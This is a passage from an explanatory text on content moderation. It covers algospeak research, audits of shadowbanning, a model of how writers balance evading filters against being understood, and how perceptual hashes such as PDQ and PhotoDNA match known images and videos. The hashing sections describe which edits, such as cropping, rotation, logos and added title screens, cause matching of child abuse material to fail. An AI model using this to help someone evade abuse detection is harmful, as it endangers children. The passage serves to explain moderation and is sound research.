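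Zhao collected 200,913 recaps from 96 YouTube channels and used software to read the captions off the screen. At least 73 of the channels also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where their audiences were usually much larger. Zhao trained GPT-4o further to pick out words that looked altered and guess the originals, then checked the guesses by hand and kept 2,067 terms. These terms cover only the replacement of Chinese characters with Latin letters, as in 精L for 精灵 ("elf"), so the true amount of alteration is higher than Zhao's figures.

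About 80% of the channels and 15% of the videos contained altered words, but even creators who altered words mostly wrote them normally. They altered terms about killing most often, 5.51% of the time. Zhao's counts for all topics add up to about 90,000 altered words among 3.3 million uses, or 2.7%. Creators who were sure that a platform punished a word would presumably disguise it nearly every time, so the low rates look more like occasional precaution by people who weren't sure. The rates don't prove that the plain words were safe on Douyin, because the videos came from YouTube and Zhao had no record of what Douyin had removed or shown to fewer people.

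Creators disguised "first", "last" and "most" over 10,000 times, although these words have nothing to do with sex or violence. Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims such as "the best", and Douyin tells its merchants to avoid them. A film recap that mentions the first victim isn't an advertisement, so these creators were applying a rule for sellers to ordinary storytelling.

Zhao also tested Cizhua and Check51, two commercial tools that Chinese creators use to look for risky words before posting. Zhao restored the original words in a random 5% of the caption text and ran the tools on it. Creators had altered 171 words in that sample, and the tools together flagged only 61 of them. Cizhua also raised 947 flags on words that creators had left alone, and Check51 raised 3,116. Check51 oddly classed "suicide" among superstitious and pseudo-scientific words. Zhao notes that companies selling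 such tools have an incentive to exaggerate the danger. The tools may reflect creators' worries, and perhaps add to them, but they are a poor guide to what Douyin filters.

Douyin has tried to correct these beliefs. Liang Li, a Douyin vice president, said that terms like 米 (*mi*, "rice"), a popular substitute for "money", "are just rumors being spread around", and that the word restrictions apply to e-commerce rather than to ordinary users. Zhao thinks creators kept substituting words because they didn't trust the company. They had seen others penalized, or watched their own view counts rise and fall without explanation.

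### Creators with something to sell

Zhao found that creators altered words less often in videos with advertisements. Zhao had expected creators with advertising income to alter more words, because they had more to lose. The comparison was between recaps in which the creator read out a sponsor's message partway through and those without one, allowing for caption length, audience size and each channel's usual rate of alteration. The rate was 1.26 percentage points lower in videos with an advertisement, and 3.11 points lower for the 189 most frequently altered terms. Zhao calls the second figure an increase in one sentence of the paper, but the coefficient in the results table is negative, and the relationship is also described as negative in the abstract.

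The overall decrease hides differences between topics. The table below gives the share of words that creators altered in all the recaps, in the videos with advertisements, and in videos without advertisements that the same channels posted on the same days.

| Topic | All recaps | Same day, no advertisement | With advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 5.51% | 6.55% | 3.61% |
| Poison and drugs | 4.25% | 5.41% | 2.56% |
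| Weapons | 3.47% | 5.78% | 2.45% |
| Police | 3.18% | 3.33% | 1.33% |
| Blood | 2.44% | 2.91% | 3.40% |
| "Most", "first" and similar | 1.79% | 2.21% | 3.02% |

Creators with a sponsor altered more of the absolute terms that the advertising rules restrict, such as "first" and "most", and fewer words about police or weapons. Zhao takes this as a sign that they responded to explicit warnings. That is plausible for the absolute terms, but Zhao couldn't explain why the same creators altered fewer of the other words. The evidence is also thin, since only 498 videos had advertisements, and a separate analysis found no significant change in a channel's habits after its first advertisement.

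### The music festival in Los Angeles

In August 2025, thousands of people posting about protests in Los Angeles against raids by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) called them a music festival. One creator, filming in front of a marching crowd, told viewers that he had to call it a music festival or TikTok might take the video down. The Daily Dot's *Activists are renaming protests “music festivals” to outsmart the TikTok algorithm* (2025) reported that many users had the impression that TikTok was suppressing anything about protests.

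Aleksic found no evidence that social media companies had suppressed news of the protests, BBC News reported. He said that TikTok prevents very political videos from clustering together but generally allows coverage of protests. He thought the "music festival" code had spread because people were unsure what TikTok would censor and overcorrected. Viewers enjoyed being in on the joke, and their engagement helped the videos spread. The coded videos then did better than ordinary videos about the protests, which people took as proof that the censorship was real.

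According to Newser's *Political Protests Have Their Own New Code* (2025), which relays reporting by Axios, some people may also have used the code to avoid drawing attention to individual protesters. They would have had this reason even on a platform with no filter.

When BBC News asked about forbidden words later that year, YouTube said it had no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok also called the idea a myth. These denials did not address protests specifically.

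### Mistaken users or hidden penalties

The companies' denials fit the view that users are wrong about the filter, and so does the continued use of "unalive". If TikTok wanted to limit videos about killing, it could have started filtering that word long ago, since its meaning is widely understood.

But a company could truthfully say that it bans no words while its trained classifier, which needs no word list, gives posts containing "sex" a higher score than posts without it. Users who imagine a secret list would then be right that the word counts against a post, even though no list exists.

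Companies have also reduced the reach of posts before. Besides the leaked instructions from 2019, BBC News reports that Meta openly limited political content between 2023 and 2025, and that TikTok admitted in 2023 to having a "heating" button that staff used to make chosen videos go viral. Separate investigations by the BBC and Human Rights Watch found that Facebook and Instagram had restricted Palestinian users after the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023. Meta admitted to "mistakes" but denied deliberately suppressing anyone. TikTok, Meta and YouTube say they always tell users when they remove or suppress a post for breaking a rule. This history explains why people doubted the companies' statements, though it doesn't show that TikTok penalized the word "protest" in August 2025.

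Experts accept some claims of suppression but doubt others. Aleksic saw no sign of a filter on the protests, but had told Reuters a month earlier that TikTok suppresses the word "kill".

### Why falling views prove little

In a US survey, 44% of users who concluded they had been shadowbanned had relied on a drop in likes, views or similar figures, and 42% had checked from a second account, according to Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*. In 2020, Black creators accused TikTok of suppressing videos about Black Lives Matter, citing views that had fallen far below what they expected from their follower counts and other recent videos, according to The Daily Dot.

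Ibrahim and Girmay tested how misleading such comparisons can be. They recorded the public view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts every hour for most of April 2026. The accounts took opposing sides on US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, or Israel and Palestine. The researchers then compared the two sides' views per thousand followers.

When the researchers counted every hourly reading as a separate observation, the difference on Israel and Palestine appeared to have less than a 1 in 10^140 chance of arising if the sides were really alike. But a video's view count barely changes from one hour to the next, so each extra reading adds hardly any information. When they reduced each account to a single value, the difference disappeared on all three subjects. They also assigned accounts to sides at random, so that any difference could only be chance. The hourly method still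 found a "significant" difference 95% of the time, compared with about 4% for the account method.

This is strong evidence against one common way of proving a shadowban, but much weaker evidence that TikTok treats everyone alike. With about 30 accounts on Trump and 25 on Israel and Palestine, Ibrahim and Girmay could rule out only fairly large gaps. They could not exclude a gap in which a typical account on the favored side outperformed one on the other side in nearly three out of four pairings. On immigration enforcement, the subject of the Los Angeles protests, they had only 11 usable accounts and drew no conclusion. Their design also compares political sides rather than words, so if TikTok showed every video containing "protest" to fewer people, both sides would lose views and the comparison might show no difference.

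### Evidence that could separate the explanations

The companies could settle much of this themselves. View counts depend on both how widely a platform offers a video and how people respond to it. TikTok's internal logs would show whether it had lowered a video's ranking before many people saw it, or had offered it normally and people had scrolled past. Ibrahim and Girmay say that only such records could separate demotion from audience behavior in data like theirs. A platform could also run an experiment, applying a suspected penalty to a random half of similar posts and comparing the reach of the two halves.

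Outsiders have weaker options. They can compare accounts that match in size, language and region, track new videos from the moment they are posted, and choose their analysis before seeing the results. They can also check directly whether accounts are hidden. Ibrahim and Girmay cite Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, who repeatedly tested about 25,000 US Twitter accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and concentrated among accounts that behaved like bots. That result is from 2023 and a different platform, so it is weak evidence about TikTok now.

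To test whether a particular word matters, researchers could post otherwise identical videos from randomly chosen accounts, some with the plain word and some with the code. More views for the coded version wouldn't prove that a filter had held back the plain one, because the code can be part of the attraction, as "music festival" was in Los Angeles. Researchers would also need to measure how viewers respond to each wording when no algorithm decides who sees it.

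## What happens after words are restricted

People who worry about filters usually have to guess what the platform did. Instagram's restriction of a set of eating-disorder hashtags in 2012 is a rare exception, and researchers later compared posts from before and after it.

The tags belonged to pro-eating-disorder communities, whose members treat anorexia and bulimia as acceptable ways of living rather than as illnesses. Instagram stopped showing search results for some of the tags, though people could still attach them to posts. Instagram left other tags searchable but added a warning with links to sources of help.

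### Seventeen tags and 672 variants

Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, studied 2.5 million posts from these communities, dated 2011 to 2014. Because of the ban, they couldn't query many of the restricted tags directly. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), who reanalyzed the same collection in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, describe how the 2016 team worked around this. The team spent 30 days gathering posts with nine related tags that still worked, then used other common tags in those posts to collect 6.5 million more. Among the 200 most popular tags, it found 17 that Instagram had banned or put behind a warning. The researchers then searched for similar strings and judged by hand which were altered spellings of the 17.

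A Georgia Tech study of Instagram found 672 variants of restricted tags, almost 40 for each tag. One tag had 107, according to the university's press release, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help*. Stevie Chancellor, who led the study, said in the release that people "pretty much stopped using the banned terms". Posts with variants received 15–30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags, and carried more tags about self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide.

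Some of the 672 variants probably had nothing to do with evasion. Two of the three most common variants that differ from a restricted tag by one character are ordinary English words, a plural and an adjective, which people could use without thinking about filters. Variants with this mildest kind of change appeared in 41% of the posts, so they strongly affect any count of how many people had switched to altered tags.

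### Whether the restriction caused the changes

There is fairly good evidence that the restriction led people to alter their tags. Stewart and colleagues compared Instagram with Twitter, which had not restricted the same tags. Of 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014, 15.0% contained a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. On Instagram, the average share of posts with a variant was 13.1 percentage points higher after the restriction than before it. On Twitter, the difference was 3.4 points, small enough to be chance. Only 23 of the tweets contained a variant that differed from the original tag by more than one character.

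The comparison is imperfect because the Twitter sample is small and covers only three months before the ban. The researchers also had to estimate the date of the ban, April 1, 2012, because Instagram hadn't published it, and the two platforms had somewhat different users. Still, these limitations seem unlikely to explain why one platform had heavily altered tags and the other had almost none.

The share of Instagram posts containing a "variant" rose 13 points to around half, which suggests that many posts already contained one before the ban. That would make sense if many of the variants were ordinary plurals and adjectives. The heavily altered tags are therefore a better sign of the ban's effect than the total.

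The 15–30% more likes and comments is much weaker evidence that the ban increased support for eating disorders. It compares posts with variants to posts with the original tags, some of which Instagram had removed from search. Fewer people could find those posts, so their likes may have fallen while the variants received only what the originals used to get. Munmun De Choudhury, another of the researchers, instead explained in the release that a search now turned up dozens of similar uncensored tags, which gave people more content to view and engage with. Either explanation would produce the same gap. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare the variants with the original tags before the ban and allow for Instagram's growth in the meantime.

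The second analysis of the data also makes the gap look smaller. Stewart and colleagues compared posts by the same member, accounting for the date, the subject and the number of tags. Posts with more tags got more likes, as one would expect if people search for tags to find posts. Heavier alteration also went with more likes, though not with more comments. Once the researchers had accounted for how heavy the alteration was, the mere presence of a variant made no further difference. Read in the usual way for a logarithmic scale, their result is about 1.3% more likes for each changed character, or about 5% for four changes. Most of the original gap may therefore come from who was posting and how many tags they used.

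The finding about self-harm has a similar problem. People who learned the new spellings were probably more committed to the community than people who didn't. If the less committed members left after the ban, the remaining posts would be more disturbing on average even if no member had changed what they wrote. Researchers could check this by comparing the same people's posts before and after the ban.

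The data also don't include anyone who would have searched for a plain tag in 2013, found nothing and given up. A platform that restricts a tag presumably hopes many people will do this, but a collection of posts can't count them. The study therefore can't support the release's headline claim that banning words "makes it worse." The evidence better fits Chancellor and colleagues' conclusion that the communities were still active and thriving despite the moderation.

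*Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs*, a systematic review, describes work by Moreno and colleagues on what happened after Instagram blocked searches for a self-harm tag. Ambiguous replacement tags appeared, and the number of search results for each grew substantially over 150 days. This shows that people went on posting under the new tags, but not whether more people were posting about self-harm than before the block, because the total grows whenever people add posts faster than they delete them.

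More recently, *Digital mental health and hidden support* analyzed self-harm posts on TikTok and found that none carried the platform's notice for sensitive content. The researchers suggest that indirect or coded language may be one reason. The titles of 82.2% of the posts didn't mention mental illness. However, the sample leaves out any posts TikTok had already removed, and some users may have left mental illness out of a title without trying to avoid a filter.

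### Newcomers and heavier alterations

Stewart and colleagues studied how much the altered tags differed from the originals, and who altered them. They measured the difference as the fewest characters one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other. The difference between "sex" and "seggs" is three, because one has to replace the "x" with a "g" and then add another "g" and an "s".

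Altered tags became more common over the period, and the growth was in the more heavily altered ones. Variants at a distance of four became much more likely, while those at a distance of one became slightly less likely.

Newcomers led this drift. Stewart and colleagues counted members as newcomers for ten weeks after their first post with one of the tags. Newcomers used more variants, and more heavily altered ones, than longer-standing members did. Individuals returned toward the standard spellings as they stayed, but new people kept arriving with more heavily altered tags, so the community as a whole moved further from the originals. Members who stayed for at least ten weeks were also slightly more likely, by about 4%, to use variants than those who soon left.

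The Instagram members picked up the latest expressions as newcomers and later gave them up, which is unusual. In an earlier study of beer forums, which Stewart and colleagues cite, newcomers did the same at first, but then kept those expressions for good and came to sound old-fashioned.

The researchers offer three possible reasons for the newcomers' behavior, none of which they could test. New members may have used extreme spellings to prove that they belonged, or to claim a tag of their own. Or they may have been former members who returned under new names after Instagram closed their accounts, and took more care the second time. In that case the "newcomers" would be the members with the most experience of moderation, which would change the meaning of the result. Another plausible reason is that a new account has few followers and depends on search to find readers, while an established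 one can reach its followers with any spelling.

Evasion alone doesn't explain why the alterations grew heavier. If Instagram blocked only particular tags, changing a single character was enough to get around the block. De Choudhury described searches that returned dozens of uncensored variants, which suggests that many mild alterations still worked. Members may have expected Instagram to block the mild variants next. They may also have been following a fashion, as people did on TikTok when they altered words that no filter targeted.

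A few popular tags may also account for much of the drift. The collection contained 221 variants at a distance of two, but they appeared in only 2% of posts, while the 50 variants at a distance of four appeared in over 10%. Heavier alteration by this measure didn't necessarily make a tag harder to read. Of the six most common variants at distances of three and four, five kept every letter of the restricted tag and only added characters, so a person would recognize them at once.

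### How much alteration a reader can take

Readers have to understand a coded word in a sentence, while a coded tag only has to help them find a post. Vanderbilt Law School's *Algospeak Jailbreaking the Marketplace of Ideas* gives the example of a TikTok user who described a sexual assault and replaced the restricted term with "mascara". The actor Julia Fox thought the post was about makeup and made an insensitive remark. People who knew the code accused her of belittling sexual assault, and she apologized.

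The user's wording had got past the filter, if there was one, but a reader had not understood it. Fillies and colleagues, whose COVID-19 detection experiment appears earlier, built a model of this trade-off between evading software and being understood. They started from the psychologist Herbert Clark's view of conversation as something that speakers and listeners do together, using knowledge they share. Clark distinguishes the people a speaker is addressing from bystanders who overhear. In algospeak, the bystander is the moderation software. Classical cryptography has the opposite aim of keeping people from reading a message that machines process easily.

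The model has two curves over *d*, the amount by which a writer has altered a message. The first, *U*, is the share of readers who still recover the original meaning:

*U*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*α*(*d* − *β*)))

This is a logistic curve, the same S shape that turned word weights into a score in the contraception example, but here it falls as *d* rises. Half the readers understand the message when *d* equals *β*, and *α* sets how steeply understanding drops around that point. An altered text that no longer has the original meaning counts as a failure even if readers think they understand it. The second curve, *D*, is the chance that the software flags the message, and it also falls as *d* rises.

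A writer who wants to reach as many people as possible then looks for the amount of alteration at which this product is largest:

*U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*))

Writers trying to evade moderation have to alter a message enough that the software misses it, but not so much that readers can't understand it. Fillies and colleagues use the term "majority understandable modulation" for the point at which most of the audience can no longer follow the message. They expect a writer's best choice to be just short of that point.

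The assumption about reach holds for both someone who spreads misinformation to strangers and the nurse who wants her advice on breast checks to reach as many women as possible. It doesn't hold for a closed group, whose members may not want outsiders to understand them.

### An illustrative calculation

In this example with invented numbers, a message altered by an amount *m*, in arbitrary units, goes undetected with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*m* − 3)), and a reader understands it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*m* − 4)). Half of the messages go undetected at *m* = 3, and half of the readers understand the message at *m* = 4. The platform then installs a better detector, which half of the messages get past only at *m* = 5. Readers' ability to understand altered messages doesn't change.

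| Alteration *m* | Understood | Undetected, first detector | Both | Undetected, better detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | **0.39** | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.38 | **0.14** |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

When the two curves are equally steep, the product always peaks halfway between their midpoints. With the first detector that is at *m* = 3.5, where each chance is 0.62 and the product is about 0.39. With the better detector the peak moves to 4.5 and falls to about 0.14. The height of the peak depends only on the gap between the midpoints. If *a* is the detector's midpoint and *b* the readers', it equals

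(1 / (1 + e^(−(*b* − *a*)/2)))²

The writer therefore loses nearly two thirds of the audience to the better detector, even after adapting perfectly. A writer who doesn't notice the change and stays at 3.5 does a little worse, at 0.11. With better detection, the writer's best choice is also a heavier code. Only 38% of readers understand the message at the new peak, so the best choice now lies beyond the point where most of the audience is lost. Fillies and colleagues expected it to lie just short of that point, which holds here only as long as readers can handle more alteration than the detector can.

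The multiplication also somewhat overstates the writer's chances because it assumes that, for a given amount of alteration, whether readers understand a message is independent of whether the software detects it. A clue that helps a person decode a message, such as a revealing word nearby, will often help the software too. The messages that readers understand would then be the ones the detector is most likely to catch, so the share that is both understood and undetected would be smaller than the product.

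### Language models in place of readers

Fillies and colleagues checked the shape of the curves with the 700 altered sentences from their detection test, which cover seven kinds of alteration at five levels. The seven language models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and three openly available models from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Each model stood in for both the detector and the reader. A restored word counted as correct only if it was at least 95% similar to the original.

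Detection fell significantly as the alteration increased in 42 of the 49 combinations of seven models and seven kinds of alteration, and understanding fell significantly in 33. The general claim that both decline holds up fairly well. The exact shape of the curves is much less certain, because each curve is based on only six points, including the unaltered sentences. A logistic curve fitted some results very closely, but fitted others worse than a flat line.

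In at least 35 of the 49 combinations, the fitted midpoints show that the model's ability to restore the words fell below half at a lower level of alteration than its ability to flag the sentence. Fillies and colleagues don't dwell on this pattern. It resembles the case of the better detector in the calculation above, where the writer loses most readers before getting past the software. If people read as these models did, few kinds of alteration would leave the writer much room to evade the software and still be understood.

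People probably don't need to restore the exact word, which is harder than getting the gist. A person who takes "accountant" to mean some kind of sex work has understood enough. In some cases a model flagged a sentence whose altered words it couldn't restore, perhaps because of the odd wording alone, whereas a human reader normally has to understand a claim before judging it false.

Fillies and colleagues call the work, which covers one subject in English, a proof of concept and say that experiments with human readers are still needed. Researchers have so far measured how the software responds but only approximated how human readers would.

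### How shared context moves the second curve

The midpoint of the readers' curve, *β*, depends on the audience. The more background readers share with the writer, the higher *β* is, and the more heavily altered a message they can follow. In the illustrative calculation, if a group's midpoint moves from 4 to 6 after months of using the same codes, the peak against the first detector rises from 0.39 to 0.67. Against the better detector, the peak is 0.39, the same as the writer's original peak against the first detector, so the group's shared knowledge has canceled the whole improvement in detection.

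Experiments with pairs of people support this part of the model. In a repeated reference game, one person describes the same objects over several rounds so that a partner can pick them out. *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (2019) describes how pairs settle on short private names that differ from their first descriptions. Practice alone doesn't easily account for this, because speakers shorten their descriptions only when the partner gives signs of having understood. When researchers replaced the listener with a newcomer after six rounds in *From partners to populations* (2021), speakers went back to longer descriptions and then began to shorten them again.

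Although the games had no filter and a short name isn't the same as a disguised one, both kinds of name depend on a listener who can recover the meaning from past exchanges. The games show how quickly a speaker loses the benefit of those exchanges when the listener changes. A writer on a public platform is usually in the position of the speaker with a new partner, except that strangers keep arriving and the writer can't see which of them are confused. Comments reveal some misunderstandings, including Fox's, but not those of viewers who scroll on without commenting.

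Some kinds of code also take more knowledge to recognize than others. Agarwal and Falade (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, analyzed 13,780 Reddit posts that scored high for evasion, out of more than 721,000 in discussions of climate change. They concluded that people of any background could recognize a euphemism, but that only people with expertise noticed when a writer was misusing scientific jargon. In the terms of the model, the readers' curve for the same post lies in a different place for experts than for everyone else. The study relies partly on a language model's ratings of how harmful the posts were, though these agreed well with experts' ratings, with a kappa of 0.73.

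When a code such as "unalive" becomes common, detection software can learn it too, because explanations of it end up in the training text of language models. If a code stays inside a small group, only the group's members understand it, because the software has no explanation to learn from. But members can't use it to reach a large audience without explaining it to outsiders, in posts that the platform can also read.

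## How hash matching recognizes copies of known images and videos

Matching software can use two kinds of hash, or fingerprint, to recognize a picture the platform has already judged. A cryptographic hash matches only exact copies, while the perceptual hashes described earlier also match copies that look nearly the same.

### Why an exact fingerprint isn't enough

Programs calculate a cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-256, from the exact bits of a file. If one bit changes, so does the whole hash. Cole (2026) calls this the avalanche effect in *Similarity at scale*, an introduction to the subject, and explains that it stops attackers from learning anything about a file from its hash. If one pixel of a photo becomes slightly darker, people will see the same photo, but the new hash won't resemble the old one.

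Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, tested hashing on material from Australian police investigations. They report that files often gain a watermark or text, or change format, as people share them. Sometimes the sender makes these changes deliberately, and sometimes the service makes them automatically. Investigators have to look at every copy that the software fails to recognize. Dalins and his colleagues conservatively estimate that Australian police look again at abusive material hundreds of thousands of times a year.

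A perceptual hash is calculated from the picture as it appears on the screen, so two files with very different bits can have nearly the same hash. It takes somewhat longer to compute than an MD5 hash. Dalins and colleagues found that, on a laptop, most perceptual hashes took up to about 0.08 seconds, while 90% of MD5 hashes took less than 0.02 seconds.

### From a picture to 256 bits

Facebook, now Meta, published the perceptual hash PDQ in August 2019 for anyone to use. Twenning, Baier and Göbel (2023), in *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning*, summarize the steps from Meta's technical paper. Two open-source versions of the algorithm, *pdq* (2026) and *gopdq* (2026), follow the same steps and fill in some details:

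1. The program shrinks a large picture to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
2. It discards the color and keeps the brightness of each pixel, which it calculates as 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue.
3. It blurs the picture and shrinks it to 64 × 64 values, in such a way that every pixel contributes to the result.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine texture. It keeps only a 16 × 16 block of numbers, for the broadest patterns.
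5. It finds the median of these 256 numbers and writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

Twenning and colleagues leave out the first step, which is to shrink the picture. This step saves time, since averaging a picture with millions of pixels takes too long, according to Meta's paper as quoted in *gopdq*. Programs shrink pictures in slightly different ways, so two versions of PDQ may give slightly different hashes for the same file.

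The last step explains much of the hash's stability. Suppose a tiny version of PDQ kept only four numbers, 9, −2, 4 and −7. The median is 1, so the hash is 1010. After a messaging app compresses the picture, the numbers might be 8, −3, 5 and −6. All four have changed, but the median and the hash are the same. Raising the contrast multiplies all the numbers by roughly the same factor, so the same ones stay above the median.

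A slight change to a picture can push a number close to the median to the other side of it, flipping a bit. In a photo of a blank wall, most of the numbers are small and close together, so many bits can flip at once. PDQ therefore also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100, based on how much the brightness varies across it. According to *pdq*, Meta recommends discarding hashes with a score of 49 or less.

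### Counting the bits that differ

A program compares two hashes by counting the positions at which they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. The hashes 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their Hamming distance is 2. Dividing by the length, 8, gives a normalized distance of 0.25.

Cole shows how far a PDQ hash moves when someone alters a picture in various ways:

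| Compared with the original picture | Bits that differ, out of 256 | Normalized distance |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression to 20% of the file size | 2 | 0.01 |
| Shrinking by 75% | 10 | 0.04 |
| Noise added to 40% of the pixels | 14 | 0.05 |
| Cropping by 10 pixels | 18 | 0.07 |
| A different picture | 120 | 0.47 |

Meta recommends treating two PDQ hashes as a match if they differ by 31 bits or fewer, according to *pdq*. The PDQ technical paper suggests a threshold of 30, 20 or less, and leaves the choice to the system's builder. Dalins and colleagues used 30.

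The difference between 30 and 31 hardly matters, because PDQ distances are almost always even. Half of the 256 numbers are above the median, so a normal hash has 128 ones and 128 zeros. If one bit changes from 1 to 0, another must change from 0 to 1. Odd distances occur mainly with poor-quality pictures in which several numbers are tied at the median.

The choice between 20 and 30 matters more, and it involves the same trade-off as setting a classifier's threshold. A lower distance threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more altered copies.

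### The arithmetic of a false match

It may seem reckless to call two pictures the same when 31 bits differ, but the chance of unrelated pictures coming that close is tiny if the bits behave like coin tosses. For two unrelated hashes of *n* independent bits, each bit has an even chance of differing, so the distance has

mean = *n* / 2 and standard deviation = √*n* / 2

For PDQ, *n* is 256, so unrelated pictures differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The threshold of 31 is 97 bits below the mean, or about 12 standard deviations. The probability of a distance of 31 or less is about 1 in 10³⁷. At that rate, a platform could compare every picture ever taken with a database of millions of hashes and expect no false match.

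Dalins and colleagues calculated how often each of the 256 bits was 1 in several large collections of real images. Without bias, every bit would be 1 about half the time, but some bits were 1 more or less often than that, especially in the police collection. The bias was smaller when they combined the collections. They attribute it to pictures of one kind tending to share a layout, such as the head and shoulders against a plain background in passport photos. If a bit is 1 in 80% of portraits, two unrelated portraits will differ on it only 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) rather than 50%.

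Bits can also change together, because one strong feature, such as a bright window, affects many wave patterns at once. In a hypothetical extreme case, the 256 bits form 64 groups of four, and the bits in each group either all differ or all agree. The average distance is still 128, but the standard deviation doubles to 16, so the threshold is only about 6 standard deviations below the average. The probability of a false match rises from 1 in 10³⁷ to about 1 in 26 billion. With 10 million hashes in the database, roughly one unrelated upload in 2,600 would match one of them, or about 380 a day on a platform with a million daily uploads.

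That is not an estimate for PDQ, but it shows why the coin-toss figure is no guarantee. Measurements on real pictures are more useful. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which most pairs of distinct images had a normalized distance above 0.3, while many normal edits kept it below 0.1. For a 256-bit hash, those are about 77 and 26 bits, and Meta's threshold lies between them. However, a figure for most pairs doesn't show how close the closest pairs are, and an upload checked against millions of hashes has millions of chances to land near one of them.

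### What ordinary changes do to PDQ

Dalins and colleagues took 225,887 images that police had reviewed and classified as child exploitation material, altered them in ways that often happen during sharing, and measured how much the hashes changed. Converting the images to another format left the hash unchanged for about 95% of them, and 99.96% were within the threshold of 30. Adding text usually changed fewer than 10 bits of the hash.

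Nearly all preview images 256 pixels long matched their originals, and most at 128 pixels did too, but many at 64 pixels did not. At 32 pixels the results were erratic, though people can't make out much in a picture that small either.

The program did much worse when a change covered or removed part of the picture. It missed just over half of the images with a large, opaque logo added, which the researchers called an extreme example. Cropping and rotation caused bigger problems, as Facebook had warned in its documentation. Cropping shifts the rest of the picture within the 64 × 64 grid, so even broad patterns of light and dark change.

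PDQ can produce eight hashes for a picture, one for each of its four quarter-turn orientations and their mirror images. Searching the extra hashes takes time, and each additional comparison could produce a false match. Dalins and colleagues regard cropping and rotation as attempts to avoid detection, but people also trim screenshots and straighten crooked photos for ordinary reasons.

### PhotoDNA and NeuralHash

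Microsoft released the older and better-known PhotoDNA in 2009. According to Madden and colleagues, over 70 companies use it, and its hashes are 1,152 bits long. Microsoft licenses it free to law enforcement and others who deal with child abuse material. Twenning and colleagues note that it has no official technical document, but the Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM* (child sexual abuse material) outlines how it works. PhotoDNA converts a picture to grayscale, divides it into blocks, gives each block a number and joins the numbers into a hash. Each company chooses how close two hashes must be to count as a match.

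Apple announced NeuralHash in 2021 to look for known abuse images on its customers' devices and in its cloud service. NeuralHash shrinks a picture to 360 × 360 pixels, passes it to a neural network trained to give similar numbers to pictures that look alike, and then compresses those numbers to 96 bits. Apple did not train the network to recognize abuse, so NeuralHash compares pictures rather than classifying them. Apple abandoned its plans after critics objected, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms*.

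A shorter hash makes it harder to distinguish copies from unrelated pictures. With 96 independent bits, unrelated hashes would differ in 48 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.9. A threshold at PDQ's normalized distance of 0.12 would be about 7.4 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 12 for PDQ. This calculation is less informative for PhotoDNA, because its hash consists of numbers for blocks of the picture, and the bits within a number aren't independent.

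### Matching videos

The simplest way to match a video is to calculate one cryptographic hash for the whole file. This detects identical copies, but it fails once someone has saved the video in another format. A platform can also select individual frames and compare them as pictures, a method the Tech Coalition describes for PhotoDNA.

Facebook published a more elaborate method for videos, TMK+PDQF, together with PDQ. The program converts every video to 15 frames per second and calculates PDQ's 256 numbers for each frame, but doesn't turn them into bits. It averages the numbers over the whole video and also calculates weighted averages that preserve information about the order of events. The result takes up 258 kilobytes, about 8,000 times as much as a PDQ hash. To save time, the program starts by comparing only the simple averages, which take up one kilobyte and are enough to tell most videos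 apart. It compares the rest only if the first comparison suggests a match.

Dalins and colleagues tested TMK+PDQF on 3,366 videos. It recognized copies with a lower bitrate, half the dimensions or a different format, but did much worse when they added a logo or cropped the picture. Adding a title screen at the start also greatly reduced recognition, probably because the extra seconds shift everything that follows and change the averages that make up the hash.

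In 2022, Meta released vPDQ, which calculates a PDQ hash for individual frames and, according to Meta, determines whether two videos match by how many similar frames they share. Suppose a stored clip has 60 frames, an uploaded compilation has 100, and 48 of the stored frames have a close match in the upload. The matches cover 80% of the stored clip but only 48% of the compilation. A platform that wants to find excerpts has to consider the share of the stored clip, because the share of the compilation shrinks as people add unrelated footage. This method should handle an added title better than averaging the frames does, since the frames without the title still match. It loses that advantage if every frame has changed, for example because someone filmed a television with a phone.

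Matching frame by frame also makes searching harder. Meta's *Goals and non-goals*, part of the documentation for its free matching software Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA), explains that vPDQ hashes vary in length and need a special index. Meta therefore left full support for vPDQ out of the current version, which uses PDQ for images and MD5 for videos. This limits smaller platforms that rely on the software. ROOST's *Hasher-Matcher-Actioner (HMA)*, the instructions for connecting HMA to another moderation tool, says that known content will match reliably even after slight modification. That is a fair description of PDQ within the limits Dalins and colleagues found, but it doesn't hold for videos, which HMA matches with MD5.

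### Shared databases

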